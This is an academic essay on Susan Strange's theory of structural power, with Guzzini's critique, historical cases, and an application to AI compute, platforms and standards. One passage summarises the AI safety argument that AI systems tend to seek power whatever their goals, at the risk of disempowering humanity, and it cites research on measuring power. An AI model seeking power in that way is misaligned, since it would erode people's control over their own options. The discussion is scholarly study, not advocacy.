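# Structural power over the frameworks of the global economy, and whether it can be measured

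## Power over people and power over the conditions they act in

Power usually means the ability of one party to get another to do something it would not otherwise do. Scholars of world politics call this relational power. Structural power is the power to shape the arrangements within which others must act, and so the choices open to them. Its holder may never give anyone an order. For example, a country whose exchanges determine how the world trades grain has some influence over a baker in Cairo, even if its officials have no contact with the baker.

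The British scholar Susan Strange put this distinction at the centre of her work, and most later writers use the form she gave it in *States and Markets* (Strange, 1988). Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, recounts that Strange took a degree in economics, reported for the *Observer* and *The Economist*, and in 1978 became the first woman to hold the Montague Burton chair of International Relations at the London School of Economics. Strange disagreed with the many American scholars of the time who believed that the United States had lost its dominance over the world economy, because she thought they were looking at the wrong kind of power.

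Strange's field, international political economy, studies the social, political and economic arrangements under which the world produces, exchanges and distributes things, and which values those arrangements favour: wealth, security, freedom or justice. Strange insisted that these arrangements result from human decisions and are neither God-given nor accidental, so it is reasonable to ask who decided on them, who gains and who carries the risk.

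### Germany and Sweden, 1940

Strange's first example of relational power is Germany making Sweden, a neutral country, let German troops pass through in 1940. A has relational power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise have done. It is usually hard to check what B would otherwise have done, but in Sweden's case the historical record provides good evidence.

In March 1940 Britain and France asked to send reinforcements across Sweden to Finland, which was at war with the Soviet Union, and Sweden refused (Bale 1966, *An Episode In Nazi Diplomacy*). In April Germany invaded Norway and soon needed the Swedish railways to supply its isolated troops at the far northern port of Narvik. Sweden let through a trainload of food, clothing, medical supplies and medical staff. Bale considers even this a clear violation of neutrality, but it fell well short of what Germany wanted.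 At the beginning of May the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, offered to deliver 48 million Reichsmarks' worth of German arms that Sweden had ordered, but only if Sweden opened its railways to soldiers and weapons. Sweden continued to refuse throughout the month.

By the middle of June Belgium and the Netherlands had fallen and the fighting in Norway was over. On 15 June Ribbentrop summoned Sweden's envoy and warned that Hitler would regard any difficulty over transit as a hostile act. The Swedish minister in Berlin told Stockholm that a refusal would have catastrophic consequences. Four days later the Swedish government gave in. Under the agreement of 8 July German soldiers travelled unarmed in closed carriages, while weapons and supplies could cross almost without limit. Some 670,000 German servicemen crossed Sweden in the next year and a half.

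Germany had been making much the same demand since early May, and Sweden agreed only after Germany threatened it. Few historical cases come closer to an experiment on A's power over B. The effect also faded as the threat weakened, and Sweden ended the agreement in August 1943, when Germany was plainly losing the war.

The Swedish government gave a different account. In a speech on 7 July 1940, the prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, described the transit as a German request to which his government had consented after careful thought, with Sweden's good in view. Hansson (1940) did not mention a threat. He had every reason to leave it out, and Bale, who worked from the diplomatic papers of both countries, is the better guide to what moved the cabinet. But Hansson also described real circumstances that Sweden faced, with seven European countries wholly or partly occupied and France having signed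 an armistice. Ribbentrop had gained nothing by withholding arms in May. His threat worked in June largely because German victories had changed what Sweden could expect if it refused. So even in this plain case of one state forcing another, background conditions gave the threat its weight. Strange allows for this in her account, where each party to a relationship has more or less power if one of them also determines the structure around it.

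### Grain futures

Strange illustrates structural power with the grain trade, particularly the American practice of dealing in futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of something at a set price on a later date. Suppose a flour mill will need wheat in December, and in June the price for December delivery is 200 dollars a tonne. The mill buys futures at that price. If wheat costs 230 dollars in December, the mill pays 30 dollars a tonne more than planned for the actual grain but makes 30 dollars on the contract. If wheat costs 170 dollars, it saves 30 dollars on the grain and loses 30 on the contract. This practice, which traders call hedging, lets the mill plan in June on paying 200 dollars a tonne, whatever the price in December.

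Strange writes that American structural power over the trade in wheat and maize allows buyers and sellers to hedge in this way, and that even the Soviet Union accepted the practice when it bought grain. The Soviet Union was the chief rival of the United States and had a planned economy, yet no American official had to threaten it. Strange does not explain why Soviet buyers accepted the practice, but a likely reason is that the sellers and the prices were already there. A market is more useful to each trader when more traders use it, so every newcomer gives those still outside a little more reason to join.

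Sweden was threatened and lost something it badly wanted to keep, whereas a grain buyer faces no threat, is safer for being able to hedge, and may be glad of the arrangement. The United States gains what Strange calls "the power to decide how things shall be done": which grades of wheat count, which currency the contracts pay out in, and whose regulators have final authority. It is also much harder to tell what grain buyers would otherwise have done. Sweden's conduct in May shows what it would have done in June without the threat, but there is no recent month in which the world traded grain without American exchanges.

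Strange's other example is insurance. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, lets small insurers pass on big risks to large reinsurers, which draws the business towards the few countries and firms able to carry such risks. Anyone who needs cover has to accept this. A position of this kind can be used to put pressure on a particular country. The G7 governments, the European Union and Britain have barred Western companies from insuring ships that carry Russian crude oil unless the buyer paid no more than a capped price, according to The Pioneer's *Putin proposes BRICS grain market, insurance mechanism to counter global pressures* (2026). That is relational power in the Swedish sense, since it aims to make Russia and its customers trade on terms they would not choose. It works only because so much of the world's shipping had come to rely on Western insurers.

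Russia has responded by trying to build alternatives in the two fields that Strange picked. At the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a grouping that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, President Vladimir Putin invited the other members to take up Russian proposals for an insurance mechanism and a grain market, but gave no details. A day earlier, reporters had asked his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whether there was any progress on the grain exchange, and he answered "No", as Zakharova (2026) reported for the Russian state broadcaster in *Подвижек по созданию зерновой биржи БРИКС нет, сообщил Песков*. By late October the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, was saying that the exchange was not simple to create but was going ahead, according to Sputnik Mundo's *La Bolsa de Cereales de los BRICS sigue adelante* (2026). These reports do not settle whether progress is slow because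 traders prefer to be where other traders already are or because the other members have little interest in a Russian project.

### Compute, platforms and standards

A framework is a lasting set of rules, facilities or conventions that fixes how an activity is normally done, as in American futures trading. A framework-setter is a state, firm or system whose decisions fix or change a framework that others use. Strange wrote mostly about states, banks and corporations. In artificial intelligence, the most likely framework-setters are those that control compute, platforms and standards.

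Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A modern AI model is a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Training tunes those settings using a large amount of data, which can keep a warehouse of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Every answer the finished model gives uses a little more chip time. Organisations without their own chips can rent time on someone else's. A developer's skill matters a great deal, but only with access to compute, and a developer who rents it depends on its owner.

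A platform is a service on which other parties build products or trade, under terms its owner sets. A mobile phone's app store is one example. The developer of a bus-timetable app reaches passengers through the store, pays any commission it charges and follows its rules, and the store's owner can change both the commission and the rules. A market owner who rents out stalls is in a similar position, except that a stallholder can usually find another market.

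A standard is a shared technical or procedural specification that lets different parties' products work together. Plugs and sockets follow standards, and so do shipping containers, which fit the cranes in nearly every large port because manufacturers make them in the same few sizes. A standard can come from a committee, a law, or a single firm whose design everyone else copied. It can bind people even if nobody owns it. A kettle maker is free to use a different shape of plug, but very few people will buy a kettle that doesn't fit their sockets.

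The grain trade combines a standard with a platform. Futures contracts specify quantity and quality so exactly that they are interchangeable, and people trade them on an exchange that sets the terms.

### Counting what an agent can reach

AI safety researchers study power because they worry that a capable machine might find it useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the argument that AI systems will have a reason to gain power almost whatever their goals are, and that humanity will lose its own power as a result, which would be a catastrophe. It also notes that there are many ways to challenge this argument. Examining the claim requires a definition of power that does not depend on what the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.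 Money gives power because it helps with so many goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals are out of reach. On this view, a machine seeks power when it moves to a position from which it could achieve more. Other researchers apply the same idea to people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, list sudden or gradual human disempowerment among the reasons why power matters to AI safety. In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure a person's power by the effective number of goals that person could attain. They propose that AI systems act to keep these numbers up, especially for those who have the least power. The system would not need to know what any particular person wants. These are all option measures, meaning that they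 measure power by the range of outcomes or goals an agent (anyone or anything that acts) can reach.

The two approaches use different vocabularies, but both concern the options open to agents. Strange wrote that a political economist must ask what options will be open in future to states, enterprises and individuals. She also wanted to know who had arranged for only those options to be available. An option measure, by contrast, takes the rules of the world as given and calculates how much an agent can do under them.

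Sweden and the grain trade show why that difference might matter. In May 1940 Sweden could still hope both to refuse the German troops and to stay out of the war. After 15 June doing both became much harder, so any sensible count of Sweden's options would fall on the day of the threat. A grain buyer's count would rise, because access to a futures market lets the buyer do things that were impossible before. On that evidence alone, American structural power looks like a benefit that the United States provides to everyone who buys wheat. The power might appear in a count of America's own options, since the United States can alter the rules and a wheat buyer cannot, but only if whoever drew up the count had included altering the rules as an option.

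A small company that rents its computing power and sells through another firm's platform is in the same position as the grain buyer. It may have more options than any company its size had ten years ago, yet hold all of them on terms that another firm can change next month. Can we tell by counting people's options whether someone else sets the conditions under which they all choose?

Whether structural power can be measured depends partly on whether Strange's term is precise enough to specify what a measure should detect. Her critics have doubted that it is, especially where nobody intended the effects. Formal models can settle questions that argument leaves open. In a small invented world where every rule is known, one can change a rule, recalculate everyone's options and see whether the numbers change. But a model cannot establish whether its invented world resembles the real one, or how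 agents behave when their behaviour isn't specified in advance. Experiments with several artificial agents help show how agents behave, though in settings far simpler than a market.

World finance provides evidence on a large scale and over a long period. States and banks have long set terms for one another, leaving records of who depended on whom and what happened in crises. Figures on who owns the chips, platforms and standards behind AI show where structural power could lie. They are weaker evidence that anyone has used it, since a firm with a large market share may have customers who could leave within a week. The episodes in which a supplier or government cut off access to AI, or changed the terms, are most like the case of Sweden in June 1940, because each has a date, conditions that can be compared before and after it, and people who had to decide what to do next.

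## Strange's argument: security, production, finance and knowledge

Strange opens her chapter on power, the second in *States and Markets*, by claiming that power determines how much weight a society gives to wealth, security, freedom and justice (p. 23; page numbers follow the second edition of 1994). For example, a market can run most of an economy only where those in authority allow it to. She therefore asks who holds power and whether they get it from armed force, wealth, or ideas that other people accept.

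### Why not economic and political power?

The usual way to sort sources of power is to separate economic power from political power. People have economic power if they have a lot of money to spend or something to sell that others badly want, and they have more power if nobody else sells it. Banks have economic power because they can finance other people's production. People have political power if they control the state or some other institution that can compel obedience.

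Strange found the distinction between economic and political power very hard to apply to real cases (pp. 25–26). A government can do little unless it can buy things, direct production and raise capital, and a company can do little business without courts and police to protect its property. Even inside a company the two are hard to separate, and calling a middle manager's obedience economic or political tells us little about it. The manager carries out the managing director's instructions because the director has the authority to give them, whether or not the manager gains by it, much as a private soldier obeys a general.

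We learn more by asking who set the conditions. Strange gives the example of a man who has power over a woman because he can knock her down (p. 37). In a society dominated by men, he may also have higher status, more legal rights and control of the family's money, in which case he doesn't need to threaten her. Someone who looked only for threats and violence would miss this power.

Structural power also covers more than writing rules. Many American scholars of the time studied "regimes", the principles, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow in a field such as trade. Strange counted the design of regimes as one part of structural power (pp. 24–25). But she complained that scholars who start from the existing rules never have to ask whose power those rules reflect. They also tend to miss subjects that have no rules, sometimes because a powerful party has kept them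 off the agenda (p. 22).

### Four sources of structural power

According to Strange, structural power comes from control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas (p. 26). She thought the same four sources operate in a family or a remote village as in the world economy.

Those who can threaten or preserve other people's safety, especially from violence, control the security structure. This also gives them power over other matters, because people who fear for their lives will give up almost anything else. A feudal baron who protects the peasants can also take a share of the harvest and judge their disputes (p. 45). The greater the danger, the more people will give up for protection, and the more readily they accept the risk that their protectors will turn on them (p. 29).

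Strange's example comes from the two world wars, when British and American warships stopped neutral merchant ships to keep goods from reaching the enemy (p. 34). A captain could carry on if he had a "navicert", a document showing that British or American officials at the port of origin had approved the voyage and the cargo. The navies could seize any ship without one, along with its cargo. A warship's hold over any one merchant vessel was relational power. But traders came to accept the system and follow its rules, so for a time the two navies set the framework for neutral trade. When the fighting ended, the Allies dropped the system because they no longer needed it, although their naval power had not declined. Strange later made a similar point about the United States, that a state can stop using structural power, or use it differently, without having lost it.

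The production structure is the set of arrangements that determine what people produce, who does the work, for whom, by what method and on what terms (p. 64). Nearly everyone depends on it for a living, so whoever can change it has influence. A class that controls production can also use its position to write constitutions, found political institutions and set legal precedents, and these are hard for others to overturn (p. 29).

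The emptying of the Scottish Highlands shows how much such decisions can affect people. The lairds, who owned the land, wanted more cash, so they let sheep run over the small plots that their clansmen farmed (p. 70). Many clansmen left for North America or Australia. Strange tells this story in a discussion of population and does not call it structural power. The lairds also used a lot of direct force to evict people. Still, the decision to use the land for sheep changed the options open to Highland families, including whether they could stay. By the late twentieth century, more and more firms were producing for a world market, so decisions of this kind affected more people in other countries (p. 30).

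**Finance.** Control over finance is mainly control over credit, the ability to spend today and pay later. The financial structure also includes whatever determines exchange rates (p. 90). Banks can create credit, but Strange thought Marxist writers had misunderstood credit because many of them still believed that someone must save money before anyone can invest it (p. 30).

Early banks looked after people's coins and noticed that depositors rarely all wanted them back at once (p. 94). Suppose such a bank holds 100 gold coins. It gives its depositors paper notes promising to pay 100 coins, then lends out notes promising another 200. A shipbuilder who borrows those notes can hire carpenters even though nobody has saved enough to pay for a ship. This works as long as people trust the notes. Whoever can win that trust can decide which plans go ahead, without owning a shipyard or commanding any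 carpenters.

In the centrally planned economies, the state held this power and used it through its own banks (p. 92). These banks had almost no reason to take a risk on an untried venture. They created capital on a large scale for new borrowers only when the state wanted something new, such as advanced weapons or the modern farms that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called for. Consumer needs, such as vegetables, had the lowest priority. Strange blames the sluggishness of these economies mainly on their limited access to credit and their lack of working financial markets.

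**Knowledge.** The knowledge structure determines what people discover, how they store it, and who passes it on to whom, by what means and on what terms (p. 121). Knowledge is unusual in that people can share it without having any less of it, although sharing may reduce its value, as with a share dealer's inside information (p. 122). So power over knowledge often consists in excluding others from it (p. 119). This power also depends more on consent than power in the other three structures does, because others must believe that the knowledge matters and that its holder has it.

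The medieval Church in Europe had this kind of power (pp. 123–124). People believed in heaven and hell and thought they needed the Church's help to reach heaven. The Church also controlled the sacred books and the Latin needed to read them. It could discipline a king by excommunicating him, which in his subjects' eyes barred him from heaven. It restricted lending at interest and expected merchants' guilds to charge just prices. It persecuted heretics and supposed witches, whom Strange sees as rivals for its authority. That authority weakened as Protestants came to believe that individuals could speak to God directly. The Church knew as much as before, but fewer people thought they needed it. Strange thought that technological knowledge had since become the kind people most wanted (p. 31).

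Strange argues that power over knowledge cannot be quantified, because it depends on what people believe about the knowledge and about those who hold it (p. 119). If she is right, no measure of structural power could be complete.

### The transparent pyramid

Strange pictures the four structures as the faces of a triangular pyramid made of clear plastic (pp. 26–27). Each face touches the other three and helps to hold them up. Particular relationships, such as that between an oil company and a government, play out inside the pyramid. She wants it balanced on a point, because resting it on one face would suggest that this structure always supports the others (p. 31).

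Marxist writers did think that one structure supported the rest, and that structural power came chiefly from production. Robert Cox, who had studied labour relations before turning to world politics, took a similar view in a 1987 book. Strange compares Cox's model to a layer cake or a club sandwich (p. 26), with production at the bottom, the state in the middle and world order on top. The state gives political form to the authority of whichever class controls production, and it responds to changes in both production and world order.

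Strange accepted much of this. She credited Cox and other left-wing writers with showing that the mode of production is the basis of one class's power over others (p. 29). But she objected that the other structures do not simply rest on production. Banks can create credit before anyone has made a profit to invest. Power over knowledge often lies partly outside the state's reach, as the Church's did, so it has no obvious layer in the cake (p. 28). She also disagreed with realists, who hold that military force must prevail in the last resort. She called this undeniably true, but pointed out that most decisions never reach the last resort (p. 32).

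Her main example of the structures working together is Marshall Aid, the American programme that helped to rebuild Western Europe from 1948 (p. 32). The United States had the strongest armed forces in the West and was the only country with atomic bombs, but military power could not restart European industry. American farms and factories could supply the food and machinery Europe needed, and the American government could lend dollars, which everyone would accept. Many people outside the United States also believed that it meant to build a better world for them too. Strange argues that military strength alone would not have given the Americans as much influence over the countries that received aid. That seems right, but all four sources of power were present at once, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

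Germany's move into the Rhineland in 1936 is better evidence, because one source of power, shared belief, was missing (p. 33). The treaty that ended the First World War had barred German troops from the area. When Hitler sent them in anyway, French forces were probably superior in men and aircraft, yet nobody opposed him. Strange's explanation is that Britain and France disagreed about whether the treaty had been wise, so they did not agree that they should enforce it.

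If no structure always comes first, the theory cannot predict which one will matter in a given case, as Strange acknowledges in her last chapter (p. 235). Knowledge affected security when the spread of knowledge about making and using small computers forced Western governments to change their rules on what firms could sell to the Soviet bloc. In the Persian Gulf, finance affected security because banks and governments lent developing countries the money to buy arms. This makes the theory flexible but hard to refute. It also makes structural power hard to measure, since a single score would require a weight for each structure, and Strange thought the weights changed from case to case.

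Strange offers a procedure for studying one sector of the economy at a time (pp. 231–234). The analyst lists recent changes in the four structures and works out how they affected the governments involved, any other authorities such as a cartel, and the market. The analyst then judges how far the authorities or market forces now determine what happens, and asks who has gained, who has lost and who carries new risks, including people in neighbouring markets. For example, deregulation weakened the airlines' cartel, which affected tourism and, through tourism, the firms that build hotels. Strange admits that judging the balance between authorities and market is partly subjective when the structures have opposing effects.

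### Changing the range of choices

A navy, a landlord, a bank and a church control very different things, but Strange explains on page 31 that all four sources of structural power let the holder "change the range of choices open to others" without seeming to press them towards any particular decision. The holder can extend the range by giving people opportunities they would not otherwise have had, or restrict it by attaching higher costs or risks to some choices, which makes others easier by comparison. She adds that this power is less visible than a direct order.

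In the first of Strange's two illustrations, parents promise their son a bicycle for his birthday if he is good and studies hard. He is still free to play with his friends, but his parents have used their control of the family budget to tilt his choice towards studying.

The parents' promise of a bicycle is an odd example of acting without direct pressure, because they know what they want and make the boy an offer to get it, which looks like relational power. The structural part is that the parents have the money and the boy has no other way to get a bicycle. If he had no hope of one, the promise gives him a new option, but if he was sure of getting one anyway, it takes an option away, because he can no longer play all summer and still have the bicycle. We can't tell whether the parents have widened or narrowed his choices without knowing what would have happened if they had said nothing.

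The other example is the oil business in the 1950s and 1960s, when the big oil companies had the means to find oil and sell it. Governments of countries with oil could grant them concessions, which are rights to extract it, and the companies paid royalties on what they produced. A government was free to refuse, but the royalties were so large compared with any other income it could hope for that refusing made little sense.

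Suppose a government raises 50 million dollars a year from other sources, and royalties from the companies would add another 100 million. If it accepts, it has 150 million to spend and can build schools or buy weapons that it could not afford before. The companies have widened its choices. Ten years later it is paying teachers and soldiers out of that 150 million, and expelling the companies would mean losing two thirds of its budget. The royalties have made expulsion much more costly, even if the companies have not changed their terms. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951 and could then sell very little oil. Strange cites Iran, and later Indonesia, as evidence that most governments could not bear the cost of expelling the companies.

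The oil companies' position weakened when the governments learned how the business worked and used the royalties they received to build up financial strength. Even then, Strange says, the governments could offer only a partial challenge. The case supports her claim that the structures affect one another, since knowledge and money both helped the governments weaken the companies' power over production.

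The word "options" appears in this passage too, and again in her account of security, where protectors gain a power to determine "the range of choices, or options available to others" (p. 45). So Strange was already writing about what option measures count, although she was hostile to counting. She thought that quantitative work on international affairs had mostly confirmed platitudes, because researchers chose what to count too arbitrarily (p. 10). One of her targets was Klaus Knorr's book on the war potential of states, which listed territory, population, raw materials and weapons but had no way to add them up (p. 37). But Knorr was counting what the powerful own, and Strange's own definition suggests a different exercise, counting what everyone else is able to do.

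The example of the boy also shows why this power is hard to measure. He could study or play both before and after his parents spoke, so a list of his possible actions would not change. A measure has to capture what each action leads to and what he would lose by taking it. Strange also defines the power as an ability, so it can exist without being used. A company that paid the same royalty for twenty years could have tried to cut it in any year, so it had power over the government's choices throughout, even though those choices stayed the same.

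### Had the United States lost its power?

Strange built this theory partly to rebut American scholars who believed their country was in decline. Since the 1970s they had blamed disorder in the world economy on the loss of American hegemony, or dominance. According to Gwynn, realists such as Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner linked American decline to the breakdown of international regimes, while the liberal Robert Keohane looked for ways states could cooperate without an American leader. In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, Strange (1987) rejected the premise they shared. She examined the four structures and concluded that the United States was dominant in all of them.

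The case for American decline relied heavily on two figures, which Strange discusses in *States and Markets* (p. 238). Between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, the United States' share of world output fell from 40 to 22 per cent, and its share of world manufactured exports from 30 to 13 per cent.

She had several objections to these figures (pp. 238–239). In the early 1950s Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war, so the American lead was unusually large and was bound to shrink. Official statistics also count restaurant meals towards national output but leave out work that people do for themselves, such as cooking at home. Americans had started paying for such things earlier than most, so when other countries followed, those countries' measured output grew faster than what they really produced. The figures also credit output to the country where it takes place, so an American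 company's factory in Europe adds to Europe's total, although its managers carry American passports and American courts can summon them. Strange compared this to judging the Ford Motor Company by the output of a single plant.

These are good reasons to think that the figures exaggerate the decline, but they do not show that American power had held steady. Strange's evidence for that is weaker. She says that the American government had gained authority over the many foreign firms that wanted to sell in its market, and that its authority in the world economy had, on balance, probably increased. She calls this a guess, based on conversations with company executives (p. 239). She also observes that international organisations had never taken an initiative that the United States persistently resisted (p. 240). This is a more useful test, because a single counterexample would refute it. But a country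 can block proposals by pressuring other members, so the observation may reflect relational power as much as structural power.

Strange argued that the world economy was in disorder because the United States, which was still very powerful, had misused its power for narrow national ends (pp. 237, 241). Drawing on the American scholar David Calleo, she argued that successive US governments had wanted both a larger welfare state and expensive defence, without raising taxes or savings to pay for them. Under President Nixon the United States devalued the dollar. If the dollar fell by a tenth against another country's currency, that country's central bank would lose a tenth of the value of its dollar reserves in its own money, even though the US government had demanded nothing from it. Inflation had a similar effect under Presidents Ford and Carter, and under President Reagan the United States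 covered record deficits by borrowing Japanese savings.

Strange thought the idea of lost hegemony was popular partly because it was "a very convenient excuse" for these failures (p. 239). If America no longer had the power to keep order, nobody could blame it for the disorder. That may explain why the idea appealed to some people, but it is not evidence that the idea was false.

Both sides expected the same outcome, since a country would fail to keep order whether it had lost its power or was misusing it. Telling the two apart would require measuring American power separately from its results. Milner and Snyder objected that the evidence in Strange's 1987 article left her arguments unproved. Strange (1988) replied that the evidence to prove her case might exist in theory but would be too difficult to collect. Other researchers have since tried to collect such evidence for finance, using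 data on banking networks and bank rescues.

Gwynn is broadly sympathetic to Strange but thinks she was sometimes too polemical and had more in common with her opponents than she acknowledged. For instance, Strange's interest in bargains between unequal partners resembles what Keohane and Joseph Nye wrote in 1977 about states that depend on each other unequally.

### Authority outside the state

Strange had always thought that groups other than governments could hold structural power. Her examples in *States and Markets* include the oil companies and the Mafia, which offered protection in return for a kind of tax and relied on old beliefs about family and honour (p. 33). In *The Retreat of the State*, Strange (1996) went further and argued that authority in the world economy was moving away from states. She thought people had failed to notice partly because governments were increasingly interfering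 in their citizens' daily lives, which made them look as powerful as ever. The book examines several kinds of non-state authority, including mafias, international bureaucrats and the "Big Six" accounting firms.

These bodies, which include mafias and partnerships of accountants, differ too much for their form of organisation to be what makes them authorities. In the chapter *Authority beyond the state*, Strange therefore identifies authority by its results, saying that someone exercises it "whenever the choices open to others are changed". This extends the idea on page 31 of the earlier book to anyone. She adds that the head of a mafia or a multinational company mostly exercises relational power, by giving orders, while a banker or an insurer mostly exercises structural power. Lloyd's of London, for example, cannot give orders to a shipowner, but the terms on which its members will insure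 a voyage affect whether it is worth making.

Companies can also change other people's choices by acting together. *The Retreat of the State* describes firms that agree to limit production, fix prices and divide up the market. Typically, each firm leaves the others alone in their home countries, where a large company can crush serious competition and charge what it likes. A customer there may never learn of the agreement and sees only one supplier with high prices. Some mafias are more like states than these companies are. Until the 1960s, most Sicilian mafia groups elected their leaders every year. *The Retreat of the State* also points out that mafias and states both run businesses but care more about their own survival than about profit.

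Defining authority by its results lets Strange compare all these bodies with governments, but it raises a problem about intention. Elsewhere in the same book, in a passage that Gwynn quotes, she defines power as the ability to affect outcomes so that one's own preferences take precedence over other people's. Suppose an insurer stops covering houses near a river after a run of floods. Banks then refuse to lend to people who want to buy there, and families who had hoped to live by the river have to look elsewhere. The insurer has changed their choices, so it has exercised authority over them. Yet it wanted only to avoid paying for more floods and had no preference about where anyone lived. Strange's idea of structural power is broad enough to include such effects, and Guzzini (1993) criticised this breadth in *Structural power*.

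## Intended, unintended and ownerless effects: what structural power can mean

Guzzini began by asking why studies of power had increasingly become attacks on realism, when realists explain world politics by the power of states and so ought to welcome such studies. He blamed a method that realists had borrowed from economics, which treats each state as an actor that chooses the best option for reaching its goals. This method explains bargains and threats well, including Germany's threat to Sweden. Writers who thought it missed other kinds of power took up the phrase "structural power", but they meant different things by it.

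Guzzini found three meanings of structural power. In the first, an actor changes the rules on purpose so that later dealings go its way. In the second, an actor's actions affect other people in ways it never intended. In the third, an arrangement favours certain people although no particular actor produces that effect. Guzzini found the first two mixed together in Strange's work.

The grain trade could supply examples of intended, unintended and ownerless effects. American regulators might limit how many futures contracts a foreign trader can hold, to keep foreigners from moving the price. The American central bank might raise interest rates to slow inflation at home and, without considering the effect on wheat, make it more expensive for a merchant in Egypt to borrow dollars to store it. A new exchange in another country might fail because traders prefer exchanges that other traders already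 use, even though nobody decided that it should fail.

### Changing the rules on purpose

In 1985 Stephen Krasner, an American scholar of international institutions, called the deliberate kind "meta-power", meaning "the ability to change the rules of the game". He used "relational power" for what an actor can achieve under existing institutions. Sociologists had been studying meta-power since the 1970s, according to *The Social Power Paradigm* (Burns, Hall and McGinty, 2016), but Krasner applied it to relations between rich and poor countries. Poor countries did badly when they bargained with rich ones, so they tried to change the institutions where they bargained. A poor country needs money to get its way in an organisation that allots votes by how much each member pays in, but if every member has one vote it needs allies, and most countries are not rich. The United States and Britain reacted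 to these efforts by leaving UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture.

Guzzini, drawing on David Baldwin, argues that meta-power fits a theory of actors choosing among options. Baldwin held that nothing is a source of power in itself. A robber who says "your money or your life" has little power over someone who wants to die. When President Truman told Stalin in 1945 that the United States had a new bomb, Stalin feigned indifference, which made the bomb less useful in bargaining. Since the situation determines which resources count, an actor can become stronger either by getting more resources or by changing the situation, for example through a rule change, so that the ones it already has count for more. The actor can weigh a rule change against its other options by comparing what it must give up now with what it would gain later.

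### The Bundesbank in 1992

Unintended effects are harder to fit in. Guzzini takes his example from the European currency crisis of September 1992. German reunification had pushed up inflation, and the government only partly reversed the tax and spending policies behind it. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, therefore kept interest rates high.

At the time, many European governments had promised to hold their exchange rates close to one another. High German interest rates made marks attractive to investors, who sold other currencies to buy them. A government whose currency was falling could raise its own interest rates, which would hurt borrowers and raise unemployment, or use its reserves to buy its own currency. Speculators bet that Britain and Italy could not keep supporting their currencies. So much money crossed borders that the central banks soon judged further support too expensive,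 and both countries gave up defending their exchange rates that month.

The Bundesbank was trying to control German prices and demanded nothing of Britain or Italy, but its decision left their ministers with worse options. In Guzzini's view, Germany was such a large part of the European system that it could manage its currency as if only Germany depended on it, though all of Europe did, and everyone else had to adapt.

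To explain why a theory of choosing actors would not call this power, Guzzini borrows a distinction between two ideas of cause from the political scientist William Riker. The first, like a recipe, lists what somebody can do to bring about a result. The second includes everything that helps to explain the result, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. Baldwin chose the first because he wanted to advise policymakers. In his theory, power means a chain that runs from A's intention to a change in what B does, and any effect outside that chain counts as a circumstance or as luck. The theory makes an exception when B anticipates what A wants and does it unasked, but even then it assumes that A wants something from B.

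If the effects of German interest rates are ownerless, like the weather, nobody needs to ask the political question of whether Germany could have raised taxes instead. Strange had insisted on asking that kind of question about the United States.

An effect can be unintended and still foreseen, which makes the example less clear than it looks. The Bundesbank's economists must have known that high German rates would strain the other currencies. The sociologist Dennis Wrong counts foreseen side effects as power, so his definition would probably cover this case. Guzzini wants a wider definition, since foresight matters only to the person who acts. An Italian shopkeeper with a bank loan pays the same interest whether or not anyone in Frankfurt thought about Italy. Guzzini prefers the approach of the philosopher Peter Morriss, who treats power as an ability that people can have without knowing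 what their actions will do.

Guzzini accepts that economic theorists can study unintended effects. A modeller can calculate how the Bundesbank's decision changes Italy's options without knowing what the Bundesbank wanted. These theorists exclude such effects from power only because they define power by intention, so a measure with a different definition can include them.

### Effects that nobody produces

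A government may drop a plan to raise company taxes because it expects investors to move their money abroad. No investor has to threaten to leave, or even know about the plan. Each looks for the best return, and together they limit what governments can do. Stephen Gill and David Law called this the structural power of capital. They thought it depended partly on the lack of a world government, because without one investors can play countries off against each other.

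Richard Ashley looked for ownerless effects in what people take for granted. He borrowed the term "doxa" from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used it for beliefs that seem too obvious to discuss. For example, "Munich" has stood for cowardice in Western politics since 1938, when Britain and France agreed there to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. Guzzini (2010) points out in *Power analysis* that anyone who sees a crisis as another Munich will find it very hard to defend negotiation, whereas someone who thinks of the First World War may find negotiation prudent. A politician can make either comparison but does not control what it means to the public.

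Guzzini agrees that such effects matter, but he objects to calling them power along with everything else, because one concept then covers too much. This can cause several problems. For example, if every unintended effect counts as power, then almost everything people do is an exercise of power, and we learn very little by calling someone powerful.

Another mistake is to infer power from benefit. A small country's merchant ships may be safe because its large neighbour's navy hunts pirates. The small country gains a great deal and pays nothing, but it would be helpless if the navy stayed in port, so it seems odd to call it powerful. If we instead say that the structures themselves have power, "power" just means constraint, and we may stop looking for people who could have acted differently.

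### Power and governance

Guzzini therefore reserves "power" for what an agent can bring about, intentionally or not, which covers both Krasner's rule changes and the Bundesbank's effect on Italy. He uses "governance" for the effects of shared practices that no particular agent controls. He admits that the choice of words is a matter of convention, but it has a practical point, because we can ask whether a powerful agent is to blame for what it did, while blaming an individual for governance makes little sense. People can still change governance, since it exists only as long as they keep up the practices behind it.

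We need both ideas to understand 1992. The Bundesbank had the power to set German interest rates, but its decision did so much damage abroad because governments and traders treated the mark as the standard for other currencies, which the Bundesbank could not have ordered them to do. The same decision by Denmark's central bank would have had little effect in Italy. If we measured only what each bank could do, the two would score about the same.

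Burns and colleagues object that this scheme does not identify the mechanisms by which power and governance work. That is true, but Guzzini says at the outset that he is offering concepts, which cannot explain anything outside a theory. He later gave a similar warning that saying the United States won a dispute because of its structural power only raises the question of how that power produced the result.

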